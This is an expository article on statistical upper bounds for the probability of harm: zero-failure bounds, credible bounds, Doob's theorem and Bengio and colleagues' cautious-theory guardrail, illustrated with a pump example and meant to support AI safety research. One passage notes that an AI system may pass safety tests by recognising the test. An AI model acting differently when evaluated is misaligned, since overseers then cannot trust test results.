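# Bounding the true probability of harm: guarantees from Bayesian posteriors and PAC-Bayes analysis

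## What is being bounded, and from what?

An upper bound on the probability of harm is a number, computed from data, that the real probability should not exceed. Engineers and regulators want such bounds because they cannot directly observe the process that determines the real probability. They see only its outcomes, usually few of them, and often none from the situation they are about to enter. Two branches of statistical theory supply bounds. One studies the probability that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, assigns to the correct explanation of the data when that explanation is among the candidates. The other, PAC-Bayes theory, came from the mathematics of machine learning and bounds the average error of prediction rules. Both kinds of bound hold with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

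### Theories and their weights

Suppose an operator occasionally restarts a pump. On ordinary days a restart sometimes causes a leak, which is only a nuisance. The harm to avoid is a burst pipe, and the operator is about to restart the pump in a hard frost for the first time.

A *theory* $\tau$ is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the observations and the harm come about. For the pump, a theory must include the probability of a leak in an ordinary restart and the probability of a burst in a restart in frost. The *true theory* $\tau^*$ is the one that generates what happens. Suppose the operator has three candidate theories, one of which is true: the pipe is sound, worn or cracked.

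The *prior* $P(\tau)$ is the weight each theory has before the data come in; here it is one third each. The *likelihood* $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability of the data $D$ if the theory is true. The operator has seen four ordinary restarts without a leak, so a theory with a leak probability of 0.1 has likelihood $0.9^4 = 0.656$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

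$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}$$

The resulting weights are the *posterior*.

| Theory | Leak, ordinary restart | Likelihood of four dry restarts | Posterior weight | Burst, restart in frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipe | 0.10 | 0.656 | 0.582 | 0.01 |
| Worn pipe | 0.20 | 0.410 | 0.363 | 0.02 |
| Cracked pipe | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.60 |

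Multiplying 0.9 by itself four times is valid only if the restarts are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each observation comes from the same distribution and none affects another, like repeated rolls of one die. If every leak weakened the pipe a little, the restarts would not be i.i.d. Observations are also not i.i.d. when someone chooses each action based on earlier results.

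### Three numbers for one action

Write $H = 1$ for the event that harm occurs and $x$ for the context, here a restart in frost. The number the operator wants is the harm probability under the true theory, $P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*)$. The operator can compute the harm probability under each candidate, which is the last column of the table, but does not know which row is the true one. The operator can also compute the *posterior average* (many authors call it the posterior predictive), which weights every theory's harm probability by its posterior weight:

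$$\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau) = 0.582 \times 0.01 + 0.363 \times 0.02 + 0.055 \times 0.60 \approx 0.046$$

The posterior average of 4.6% is a reasonable estimate of the probability of a burst, but it is not a bound. Over many pumps whose condition varied as the prior assumes, and which all had the same clean record, about 4.6% of the restarts in frost would end in a burst. But if this pump's pipe is cracked, the true probability is 60%, about thirteen times the average, which is far too low because the posterior gives little weight to the correct theory. This can happen without very unusual data, since a cracked pipe goes through four restarts without a leak one time in sixteen. If the pipe is sound, the average is too high, because the true probability is 1%.

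### The committee

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people who must forecast the harm an action would cause. Each member holds a different theory, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Averaging the forecasts gives each member an equal vote, which works if the majority agrees with the member who is right, but otherwise the committee can approve an action that is dangerous according to the correct theory.

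Taking the highest forecast avoids this failure as long as one of the forecasts is correct, because the correct forecast cannot be higher than the highest. This holds even if we don't know which forecast is correct. An average or a median gives no such guarantee, since the correct forecast may be the most pessimistic one.

Philosophers have long used a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes representing a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. It calls the set a "credal committee" in which each function represents one member's opinions. That set only has to represent what someone believes, whereas the bound on harm requires that one function in the set be correct about the world.

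Relying on the highest forecast makes the operator more cautious than necessary in some cases. If the pipe is sound, the operator leaves the pump off because of a 60% forecast when the real risk is 1%. Larger committees make this worse, since a large enough one will include somebody who expects disaster from any action. The bound is then close to 1 and therefore *vacuous*, because we know without any data that a probability is at most 1.

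Bengio and colleagues respond by dropping the assumption that the members are equally wise. They judge each member by the posterior weight of that member's theory, and search for the highest forecast only among theories that remain plausible. This helps, but the bound can now fail if the cut-off for plausibility is too high. If the operator ignored every theory with a posterior weight below 10%, the cracked-pipe theory would be excluded and the "bound" would fall to 2%, thirty times too low if the pipe is cracked. Much of the mathematics of the Bayesian bounds is about how low that cut-off has to be.

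### Two tools

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution $\mu$ is from another, $\nu$. For a finite set of possibilities it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\log\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping them generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of the leak forecast for a cracked pipe (0.5) from the forecast for a sound one (0.1) is 0.51, using natural logarithms.

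If the pipe is cracked, each i.i.d. restart adds that number, 0.51, on average to the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior weight of the cracked-pipe theory and that of the sound-pipe theory. Four restarts would therefore add about 2.0 on average, but a small sample can stray far from the average, and the four dry restarts instead lowered the logarithm by 2.35.

PAC-Bayes theory uses the same divergence, but to compare the weights on a set of predictors after seeing the data with the weights before. Picking the best of $M$ predictors by looking at data adds a term $\log M$ to the error bound. PAC-Bayes bounds generally replace that term with a KL divergence, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains. With three candidates and equal prior weights, moving all the weight to one of them gives a divergence of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, which equals the $\log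 M$ term. Moving only as far as the posterior weights in the table gives 0.26.

*Markov's inequality* concerns any random quantity $U$ that is never negative. For every $a > 0$,

$$\Pr(U \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{a}$$

If buses never run early and are 5 minutes late on average, at most one bus in ten can be 50 minutes late or more. This is an example of Markov's inequality, which requires only that a quantity is nonnegative and has a known average, so it is useful when the generating process is unknown. The standard proofs in both Bayesian and PAC-Bayes theory find a nonnegative quantity whose average has a known ceiling and which is large whenever the bound fails badly. Markov's inequality, or an extension of it to whole sequences, then limits how often that can happen. This limit is the *failure probability* $\delta$, the maximum probability that the bound is false, taken over the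 datasets that might have come up.

### Where the question comes from

Bengio and colleagues take a question from risk management and ask whether one can bound an unknown risk using quantities that can be estimated from data. Industries with dangerous equipment have long had to answer a similar question. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point to the certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

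Testing alone can yield a rough bound. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The word "probably" matters, because if failures occur independently at exactly that rate, a million-mile test will still have no failures about 37% of the time. The conclusion also holds only while the test conditions persist, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them.

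Statistical learning theory studies how well a predictor that did well on past data will do on new data from the same source. The *empirical risk* is the average loss on the past data, and the *true risk* is the expected loss on new data. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the term "probably approximately correct", or PAC, for guarantees that a learned predictor has, with high probability, a small true risk. In an example Alquier gives of such a guarantee, the true risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

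The most recent source is a proposal for AI safety by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) argues that an AI system should maintain many hypotheses, whereas ordinary training tends to settle on one, and should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm from it. His later post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, contrasts this approach with existing safety tests, which judge a system in general from a sample of special cases. A system may pass such tests only because the testers missed something or because it recognised the test. Bengio's alternative is to assess each action just before the system takes it.

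A *guardrail* is a rule that rejects a proposed action when the estimated or bounded probability of harm exceeds a threshold $C$. With $C = 0.10$, a guardrail that uses the posterior average (0.046) lets the operator restart the pump in frost, while one that uses the highest forecast (0.60) stops the restart.

For an agent that acts in a fully observed environment, Bengio and colleagues spell out how a theory yields the harm probability. The context is a state $s$ together with a proposed action $a$. The theory assigns a probability $q_\tau(s')$ to each state $s'$ that the action could lead to, and a separate specification gives the probability $h(s')$ that such a state counts as harmful. Multiplying the two for every possible next state and adding up the products gives the harm probability of the action under that theory:

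$$\sum_{s'} q_\tau(s')\,h(s')$$

The specification can come from recorded instances of harm or from a written standard that somebody has to interpret. With a written standard, uncertainty about what counts as harm becomes part of the uncertainty about the theory.

The choice among the three numbers also determines what a safety claim means. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal further with a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a harm probability $p$) by at least a set amount. The paper states its safety result relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the true process, and treats whether the data suffice for the posterior to recognise a given hazard as a separate question. In the pump example,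 this kind of guarantee covers the 4.6% but not the 60%.

### Two routes to a bound

The first route uses the Bayesian posterior to bound the probability of harm under the true theory in one particular context, such as this restart in this frost. It assumes *realisability*, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and has positive prior weight. The second route, PAC-Bayes, bounds the true risk of a set of predictors, averaged over the weights assigned to them. It doesn't assume realisability, so all the predictors may be wrong to some degree. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that these weights, though also called a "posterior", need not come from Bayes' rule. The usual PAC-Bayes bounds require i.i.d. data.

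Average risk can differ greatly from the risk in one context. Suppose one restart in a hundred takes place in frost, a restart in frost bursts the pipe 60% of the time, and other restarts never do. The average risk per restart is 0.6%. A certificate that it is below 1% would be correct, but it wouldn't help an operator deciding whether to restart in frost. The posterior route addresses that operator's situation, provided that the cracked pipe is on the list of theories. If nobody thought of it, the highest forecast among the listed theories is 2%.

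## Why does the bound hold with a stated confidence and not always?

The simplest bound on the probability of harm requires only repeated trials, without a list of theories or a set of predictors. Suppose that a system causes harm with the same unknown probability $p$ on every use, independently of its other uses, and that $n$ trials pass without harm. A system with a small $p$ will often pass all $n$ trials, so the clean record does not show that $p$ is zero. But a clean record is unlikely if $p$ is large, so we can use it to derive a bound on $p$.

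### The zero-failure bound

A system gets through one trial without harm with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Choose a failure probability $\delta$ and find the harm probability $b$ at which a clean record has a probability of exactly $\delta$:

$$(1-b)^n = \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 1-\delta^{1/n}$$

If $p$ is above $b$, the probability of $n$ clean trials is below $\delta$. Suppose an assessor declares "$p$ is at most $b$" only after a clean record. The declaration is false only if $p$ is above $b$ and the system passes anyway, which has a probability below $\delta$ whatever $p$ is. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound for small trials of new medical treatments in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.00299, or about 3 in 1,000.

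The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 trials the 95% bound is close to $3/n$, an approximation called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or no complications in a series of endoscopic operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

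For the pump in the frost, four restarts are too few to use the rule of three, but the exact formula still applies. It gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the probability of a leak in an ordinary restart, so the four dry restarts don't even rule out the cracked pipe, which would leak with a probability of 50%. They give no bound on the probability of a burst in frost, because none of them took place in frost.

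Solving the formula for $n$ shows that a claim requires $\log\delta/\log(1-b)$ clean trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. At 95% confidence, claiming a failure probability below 5% takes about 60 clean trials, and claiming one below 0.2% takes about 1,500. Lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies machine-learned control policies, needs 45 clean episodes for a 5% bound at 90% confidence.

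If some trials end in harm, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning. It finds the value of $p$ at which the observed number of harms or fewer would have probability $\delta$. One harm in 1,000 trials raises the 95% bound from 0.0030 to about 0.0047.

### Passing by luck

A longer test cannot give a bound that never fails. For any bound $b$ below 1, a system whose harm probability $p$ lies between $b$ and 1 passes all $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. For example, a system that causes harm half the time passes ten trials about once in a thousand attempts. The only bound that cannot fail is therefore 1, which is vacuous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their own results are "not hard bounds".

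Luck often makes a risk look smaller in a sample than it really is. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. If the true risk were 3%, the hospital would have about a 5% chance of seeing none.

When harm is rare, a clean record is weak evidence even of a large improvement. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a benchmark of 520 trials to compare two hypotheses, that a model's rate of harmful outputs is unchanged or that it has halved. If the original rate was 1%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of halving by about 14. If it was 1 in 10,000, the same result multiplies them by only 1.03, because a model with either rate would almost certainly have passed.

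### What the 95% refers to

How often the assessor is wrong depends on the true harm probability. The chances of error below are for 1,000 trials and a declared bound of 0.00299.

| True harm probability | Chance of a clean record | Chance of a false declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 0.002 | 13.5% | 0 |
| 0.003 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.004% | 0.004% |

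The assessor cannot know which row applies, so $\delta$ is the ceiling on the last column over every possible value of $p$. Statisticians call the chance that a method produces a true statement its *coverage*. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) stress in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* that coverage is a property of the technique, not of the limit obtained from one measurement. The same is true of the confidence in a PAC bound, so the 0.99 in the certificate quoted from Alquier is a probability over the samples that could have been drawn.

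A stated confidence of 95% means that the method gives a false bound for at most 5% of the samples that could be drawn, not that the bound has a 95% probability of being true given the sample observed. Suppose a factory makes a million systems, all with a harm probability of 0.01, and tests each one 1,000 times. About 43 will pass every test, and the assessor will falsely declare that each of these has a harm probability of at most 0.003. The guarantee still holds, because the bound is false for only about 43 systems in a million, far fewer than the 5% allowed. But someone who sees only the systems that passed would be wrong to expect 95% of the declarations to be true.

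Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues call this mistake the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (2015). They illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a population's mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the interval contains every number, and otherwise it is empty. The procedure has 50% confidence, yet anyone who has seen the data knows whether the interval contains the mean.

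Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, asked whether a computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability. He said the answer was "obviously in the negative", as Morey and colleagues recount. He recommended acting as if the value were inside, because someone who always does so will rarely be wrong. Misreading the stated confidence as the probability for a computed interval is common even among experienced and highly educated people, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

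A sentence such as "with 95% confidence, risk is below 1%" contains two probabilities. The 1% describes the system, and means that fewer than one use in a hundred causes harm in the long run. The 95% describes the test, and means that if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the bounds it produced would be true. An assessor needs 299 trials without harm to make this claim and 459 to make it with 99% confidence, but the extra trials don't make the system any safer.

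### What the confidence leaves out

The 5% covers only bad luck in the trials, not the possibility that the trials were not independent or that $p$ will be different in use. Suppose the 1,000 trials took place on ten days, and the weather on each day completely determined whether harm occurred. The assessor then has only ten independent trials, so the correct 95% bound is 26%, not 0.3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates of this kind for AI agents depend on assumptions "that audits do not test", including that results carry over to new conditions.

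The system must also stay fixed during the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold of the age-estimation software after the test, at a level that correctly classifies every under-age person in the test. They note that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. If someone adjusts a system until it passes, it will have a clean test record even if it often fails in later use.

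A system may also have a small probability of each of $M$ kinds of harm, and an assessor may want a bound that covers all the kinds that have not yet appeared. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simple solution of dividing the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the kinds, which gives each a bound of about $\log(M/\delta)/n$. For 50 kinds and 1,000 trials this is 0.0069, compared with 0.0030 for a single kind.

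Colombi and colleagues point out that if 40 of the 50 kinds have already appeared, replacing $M$ with the number of unseen kinds makes the bound fail too often, because the data then determine which kinds it must cover. They tighten the bound somewhat with a more careful correction based on the observed counts. They also prove that if the number of possible kinds has no limit, no useful bound can depend on the number of trials alone.

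### Credible bounds

Many people want the probability that $p$ is low given the data, which a confidence level does not provide. Bayes' rule gives this probability but requires a prior. A 95% *credible bound* is the smallest number $b$ for which the posterior probability that $p$ is at most $b$ is at least 95%.

A Bayesian posterior gives a probability about $p$ itself, so one can combine it with the probability of harm. Someone who is 95% sure that $p$ is at most 1%, and assumes harm is certain otherwise, should put the probability of harm on the next use at no more than $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1$, or about 6%. The 95% from a confidence bound can't be used this way.

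The two kinds of bound sometimes agree. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the 95% credible bound after $n$ trials without harm is about $3/(n+1)$. The two also tend to agree in large samples under suitable conditions. But when no harm has occurred, the choice of prior can greatly affect the credible bound.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three and a uniform prior both give an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. A prior based on the old agent, which caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, gives a bound of 0.11%. Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral can make the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

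Winkler and colleagues prefer the prior that uses what doctors know, and they argue that a high bound is not always cautious. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. The probability that she had the disorder is 1.8% if the false-positive rate is set to the rule of three's upper bound, and 5.3% if it is set to the average of their posterior. The "conservative" bound makes the disorder look less likely because a positive result is weaker evidence of illness when false positives are more common.

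Others keep the prior but try to limit the damage it can do. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of autonomous vehicles, ask the assessor only how probable it is that the vehicle meets a stated engineering goal. They then use the prior that fits this answer and gives the least favourable conclusion. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that $p$ is at most 0.0001. By their formula, 258 trials without a failure then make it 95% probable that $p$ is at most 0.003, whereas the zero-failure bound needs 998. The method guards against a badly shaped prior but not against misplaced trust in the engineering, so 258 trials are enough only if the 90% is justified.

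### A credible bound of zero

Engineers sometimes have strong reasons to think that a system has no dangerous fault. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that it has none from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no faults. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 0.999 to the theory that harm is impossible, and 0.001 to the theory that harm has probability 0.01 on each use.

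If the second theory is true, 100 trials are all clean with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. After such a record, its posterior weight is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.366}{0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0.366} \approx 0.00037$$

The posterior probability that $p = 0$ is then over 99.9%, so the 95% credible bound is 0, which is below the true harm probability of 0.01. The zero-failure bound for the same record is about 0.03, so it holds.

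Bayes' rule is applied correctly here, and the list of theories includes the true one. The credible bound still fails in 36.6% of the datasets that the dangerous system can produce, whereas a 95% confidence bound could fail in at most 5%. Without any trials, the credible bound would fail every time, because the prior alone gives a bound of 0. Heinrich and colleagues note that a 95% credible interval can have zero coverage for some true values, and the case without trials is a simple example.

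### When the truth comes from the prior

The credible bound does offer a different guarantee, which applies across systems that occur in the proportions the prior assumes. Of a million such systems, 999,000 would be harmless and 1,000 dangerous. After 100 trials each, all the harmless systems and about 366 of the dangerous ones have caused no harm, and all of these get a bound of 0. The other 634 or so dangerous systems have caused harm, which reveals the true theory, so they get a correct bound of 0.01. The bound is therefore wrong for about 366 of the million systems and correct for the rest, or about 99.96%.

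For every dataset, the credible bound is by definition true with a posterior probability of at least 95%. If the true parameter value is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from that value, the posterior probabilities match how often each value actually lies behind a given dataset. The bound is therefore right at least 95% of the time within each group of identical datasets, and so also overall. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes how statisticians use this fact to check their software. They draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, compute the posterior interval, and repeat this many times to see whether the intervals contain the true parameter as often as they should.

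The usefulness of average coverage depends on whether the prior describes real frequencies. Heinrich and colleagues consider it to be "of academic rather than practical interest" when the prior is flat, because very large values then dominate the average. In the two-theory example, the average is reassuring because dangerous systems are rare, but someone operating a dangerous system gets a false bound more than a third of the time.

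For dependent data, the $\delta$ in the bounds of Bengio and colleagues is a probability over the datasets that the true theory could generate. Their guarantee must therefore hold for the dangerous system, not just on average over the prior. This requires considering the theory that describes that system even when the theory's posterior weight is far below 5%.

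## What does a posterior guarantee when observations are independent?

When observations are i.i.d. and the true theory has positive prior weight, nearly all the posterior weight eventually settles on that theory. Bengio and colleagues use this to derive a bound on the probability of harm that holds after some number of observations. But nobody can tell from the data whether that number has been reached, so the bound has no stated confidence level.

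### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved the underlying result in 1949. Suppose a theory is drawn at random, with the prior weights as probabilities, and then generates i.i.d. observations. An observer who knows the prior, but not which theory was drawn, updates the posterior after each observation. With probability 1, the posterior converges to the drawn theory, a property called *posterior consistency*.

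*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof in two main steps. The posterior weight of the cracked-pipe theory is the observer's current probability that this theory is true. On average, the next observation leaves this probability unchanged, since an observer who expected it to rise should already have raised it. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1.

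The limit is the probability that the cracked-pipe theory is true, given an infinite record of observations. That record determines how often each outcome occurs, which identifies the true theory as long as no two theories give the observations the same distribution. So the limit is 1 for the true theory and 0 for every other.

Doob's guarantee is an average over the theories that nature might pick, and averages can hide failures, as they did with the credible bound of zero. Doob's theorem avoids this problem when the list of theories is finite or *countable*, meaning that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $F_\tau$ be the probability that the posterior fails to converge onto $\tau$ when $\tau$ is true. The theorem then states that

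$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,F_\tau = 0$$

None of the terms can be negative, so all of them are zero, and $F_\tau = 0$ for every theory with positive prior weight. The result therefore doesn't depend on the true theory being picked at random. Even a theory with a prior weight of one in a billion will eventually get nearly all the posterior weight if it is true.

### Multiplying weight by harm

Bengio and colleagues apply Doob's theorem to a countable list of distinct theories. They state in Proposition 3.1 that, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1, and that after some number $N$ of observations it stays above the weight of every other theory. The second claim follows from the first, because once the true theory has more than half the weight, no other theory can have as much.

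Their rule for bounding harm multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it predicts for the proposed action. The theory with the largest product is the *cautious theory* $\tilde\tau$:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau)$$

Proposition 3.3 states that after $N$ observations, the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ is at least as high as under the true theory. For the proof, $w(\tau)$ denotes a theory's posterior weight and $h(\tau)$ its predicted harm.

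1. The cautious theory has the largest product, so $w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$.
2. After $N$ observations $w(\tau^*) \ge w(\tilde\tau)$, so $w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)$.
3. Combining the two lines and dividing by $w(\tau^*)$, which is positive, gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$.

A theory with less weight than the true one can be chosen over it only if it predicts more harm. $h$ need not be a probability. In Lemma 3.2, Bengio and colleagues prove the result for any bounded, non-negative quantity, such as the cost of repairs up to a ceiling. $N$ depends only on the weights, so after $N$ observations the bound holds simultaneously for every action and every definition of harm.

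The table applies the rule to the pump after four ordinary restarts without a leak, and again after eight.

| Theory | Burst, restart in frost | Weight after 4 | Product after 4 | Weight after 8 | Product after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipe | 0.01 | 0.582 | 0.0058 | 0.715 | 0.0071 |
| Worn pipe | 0.02 | 0.363 | 0.0073 | 0.279 | 0.0056 |
| Cracked pipe | 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.0330 | 0.006 | 0.0039 |

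After four restarts without a leak, the cracked pipe has the largest product, so the bound is 60%, which is high enough whichever theory is true. After eight, the sound pipe has the largest product, so the bound falls to 1%, which is too low if the pipe is worn or cracked. A worn pipe gets through eight restarts without a leak 17% of the time, and a cracked one about 0.4% of the time.

The bound after eight restarts is even lower than the posterior average of 1.7%. The average adds up all three products, whereas the rule selects only the largest, which leaves out the risk spread over the other theories. So before $N$, the "cautious" theory can give a lower probability of harm than the posterior average does.

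The requirement that theories be distinct also matters for safety. Suppose some pipes turn brittle in frost and then burst 60% of the time, but leak exactly as often as sound pipes in ordinary restarts. Ordinary restarts can't distinguish the two theories, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the prior odds are 99 to 1 that the pipe is sound, but it is brittle, the weights tend to 0.99 and 0.01. The products are then 0.0099 for the sound pipe and 0.006 for the brittle one. Because the sound pipe's product is larger, the bound stays at 1% however many ordinary restarts the operator observes.

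### How long the wait is

The number $N$ marks the last time that some other theory has at least as much weight as the true one, so it depends on which theory is true and on future observations. An operator who sees that one theory has far more weight than the others cannot tell whether it is true or has fit the observations so far by chance. This is why Proposition 3.3 has no failure probability $\delta$, unlike the zero-failure bound, which gives a confidence level for any number of trials.

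Bengio and colleagues don't prove a rate of convergence, but they do describe how fast the weights move on average. As with the cracked pipe earlier, each observation adds the KL divergence of the true theory from a rival, on average, to the logarithm of the posterior odds between them. Starting from the prior odds, the average after $n$ observations is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\tau^* \mid D)}{P(\tau \mid D)}\right] = \log\frac{P(\tau^*)}{P(\tau)} + n\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau)$$

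Suppose that the pipe is sound and leaks in 10% of restarts, while the rival theory is a worn pipe that leaks in 20%. The divergence is

$$0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 0.0367$$

in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the prior odds are 1 to 99 against the sound pipe, its log odds start at $-\log 99 \approx -4.6$. They reach zero on average after $4.6/0.0367$, or about 125 restarts.

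A particular run can take much longer. A dry restart raises the log odds by 0.12, but a leak lowers them by 0.69, so each leak cancels the gain from about six dry restarts. The sound pipe is still behind in a little under half of all runs after 125 restarts, in about 8% after 300, and in about 1% after 500.

If the list is short, an assessor could calculate such figures for every candidate theory and wait long enough for the slowest one. This would give a stated level of confidence, but it requires an assumption about how different the candidates are. An infinite list may have no slowest candidate, because it can include theories with ever smaller prior weights and theories ever closer to a rival.

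Theories that differ only slightly take many more observations to tell apart. If the rival leaks in 11% of restarts instead of 20%, the divergence falls to 0.0005 and the average wait rises from 125 restarts to about 8,750. Two theories that differ this little about leaks can still make completely different predictions about a restart in frost.

Bengio and colleagues note that the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many independent quantities vary around their average, would give convergence rates if the variance of the increments were bounded across all theories. Proposition 3.1 doesn't need that assumption, so it is more general, but it doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

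### Too much caution

The rule can also give a bound far above the true probability of harm. Suppose the true theory has a posterior weight of 0.99 and predicts harm with probability 0.001, while a rival has a weight of 0.01 and predicts harm with probability 0.9. The products of weight and probability are 0.00099 and 0.009, so the rule selects the rival and the bound is 0.9. The posterior average is about 0.01. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would allow the action if it used the average and reject it if it used the rule.

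The rival predicts 900 times as much harm, so the rule keeps selecting it until the odds against it exceed 900 to 1. The odds are now 99 to 1, and if the two theories differ as the sound and worn pipes do, passing 900 to 1 takes about 60 more observations on average. After that, the bound equals the true probability. More generally, for a fixed action with a positive true harm probability, the bound eventually becomes exact, but this takes longer the smaller that probability is.

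If an action cannot cause harm, the true theory's product is always zero, so any rival that still has some weight and predicts some harm has a larger product. A rival with a weight of one in a trillion that predicts certain harm would produce a bound of 1 if no other theory predicted harm. More data shrink the rival's weight, but they don't change the bound unless they rule the rival out completely.

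Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and this rule was very conservative in their simulation, where the observations were not i.i.d. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. Such demonstrations would help most if they included outcomes to which the alarming theories assign zero probability, since only these outcomes reduce a theory's weight to zero.

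### When the theories form a continuum

Most statistical models contain too many theories to list, even in an infinite list. If the leak probability can be any value between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives positive weight to every interval of values but zero weight to each single value. The argument that extended Doob's theorem to every listed theory then fails, because a term with $P(\tau) = 0$ is zero whatever $F_\tau$ is. The rule for choosing a cautious theory also fails, because every product is zero. Replacing weights with probability densities would make the choice depend on the scale, because a density over leak probabilities and a density over their logarithms can peak at different theories.

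The guarantee in Doob's theorem holds for all theories except a set with prior probability zero. Critics have objected that this guarantee could be very weak, since a prior that puts all its weight on one theory satisfies the theorem but fails if any other theory is true. Miller replies that the theorem covers a great deal when the prior is well chosen. If each theory is described by a finite number of parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. Miller concedes, however, that the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular theory is an exception, and that there can be very many exceptions when a theory has infinitely many parameters.

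How serious this is depends partly on the number of possible outcomes. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), proved that with finitely many outcomes, as with a coin or a die, the posterior converges to the truth whenever the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of it. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives sharp bounds on how tightly the posterior concentrates around the observed proportions for a die with any number of sides. These bounds hold for every possible sequence of throws, though in an unlucky sequence the observed proportions may be far from the true ones.

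With infinitely many outcomes, giving positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth does not guarantee that the posterior converges to the truth. Freedman proved that for any wrong distribution, there is a prior that meets this condition and still leads the posterior to that wrong distribution with probability 1. At any time the data cover only finitely many outcomes, but the posterior has to describe all of them. A prior with strong assumptions about the rare outcomes can therefore keep the posterior wrong however much data is collected. This is a concern when bounding harm, which is often among the rare outcomes.

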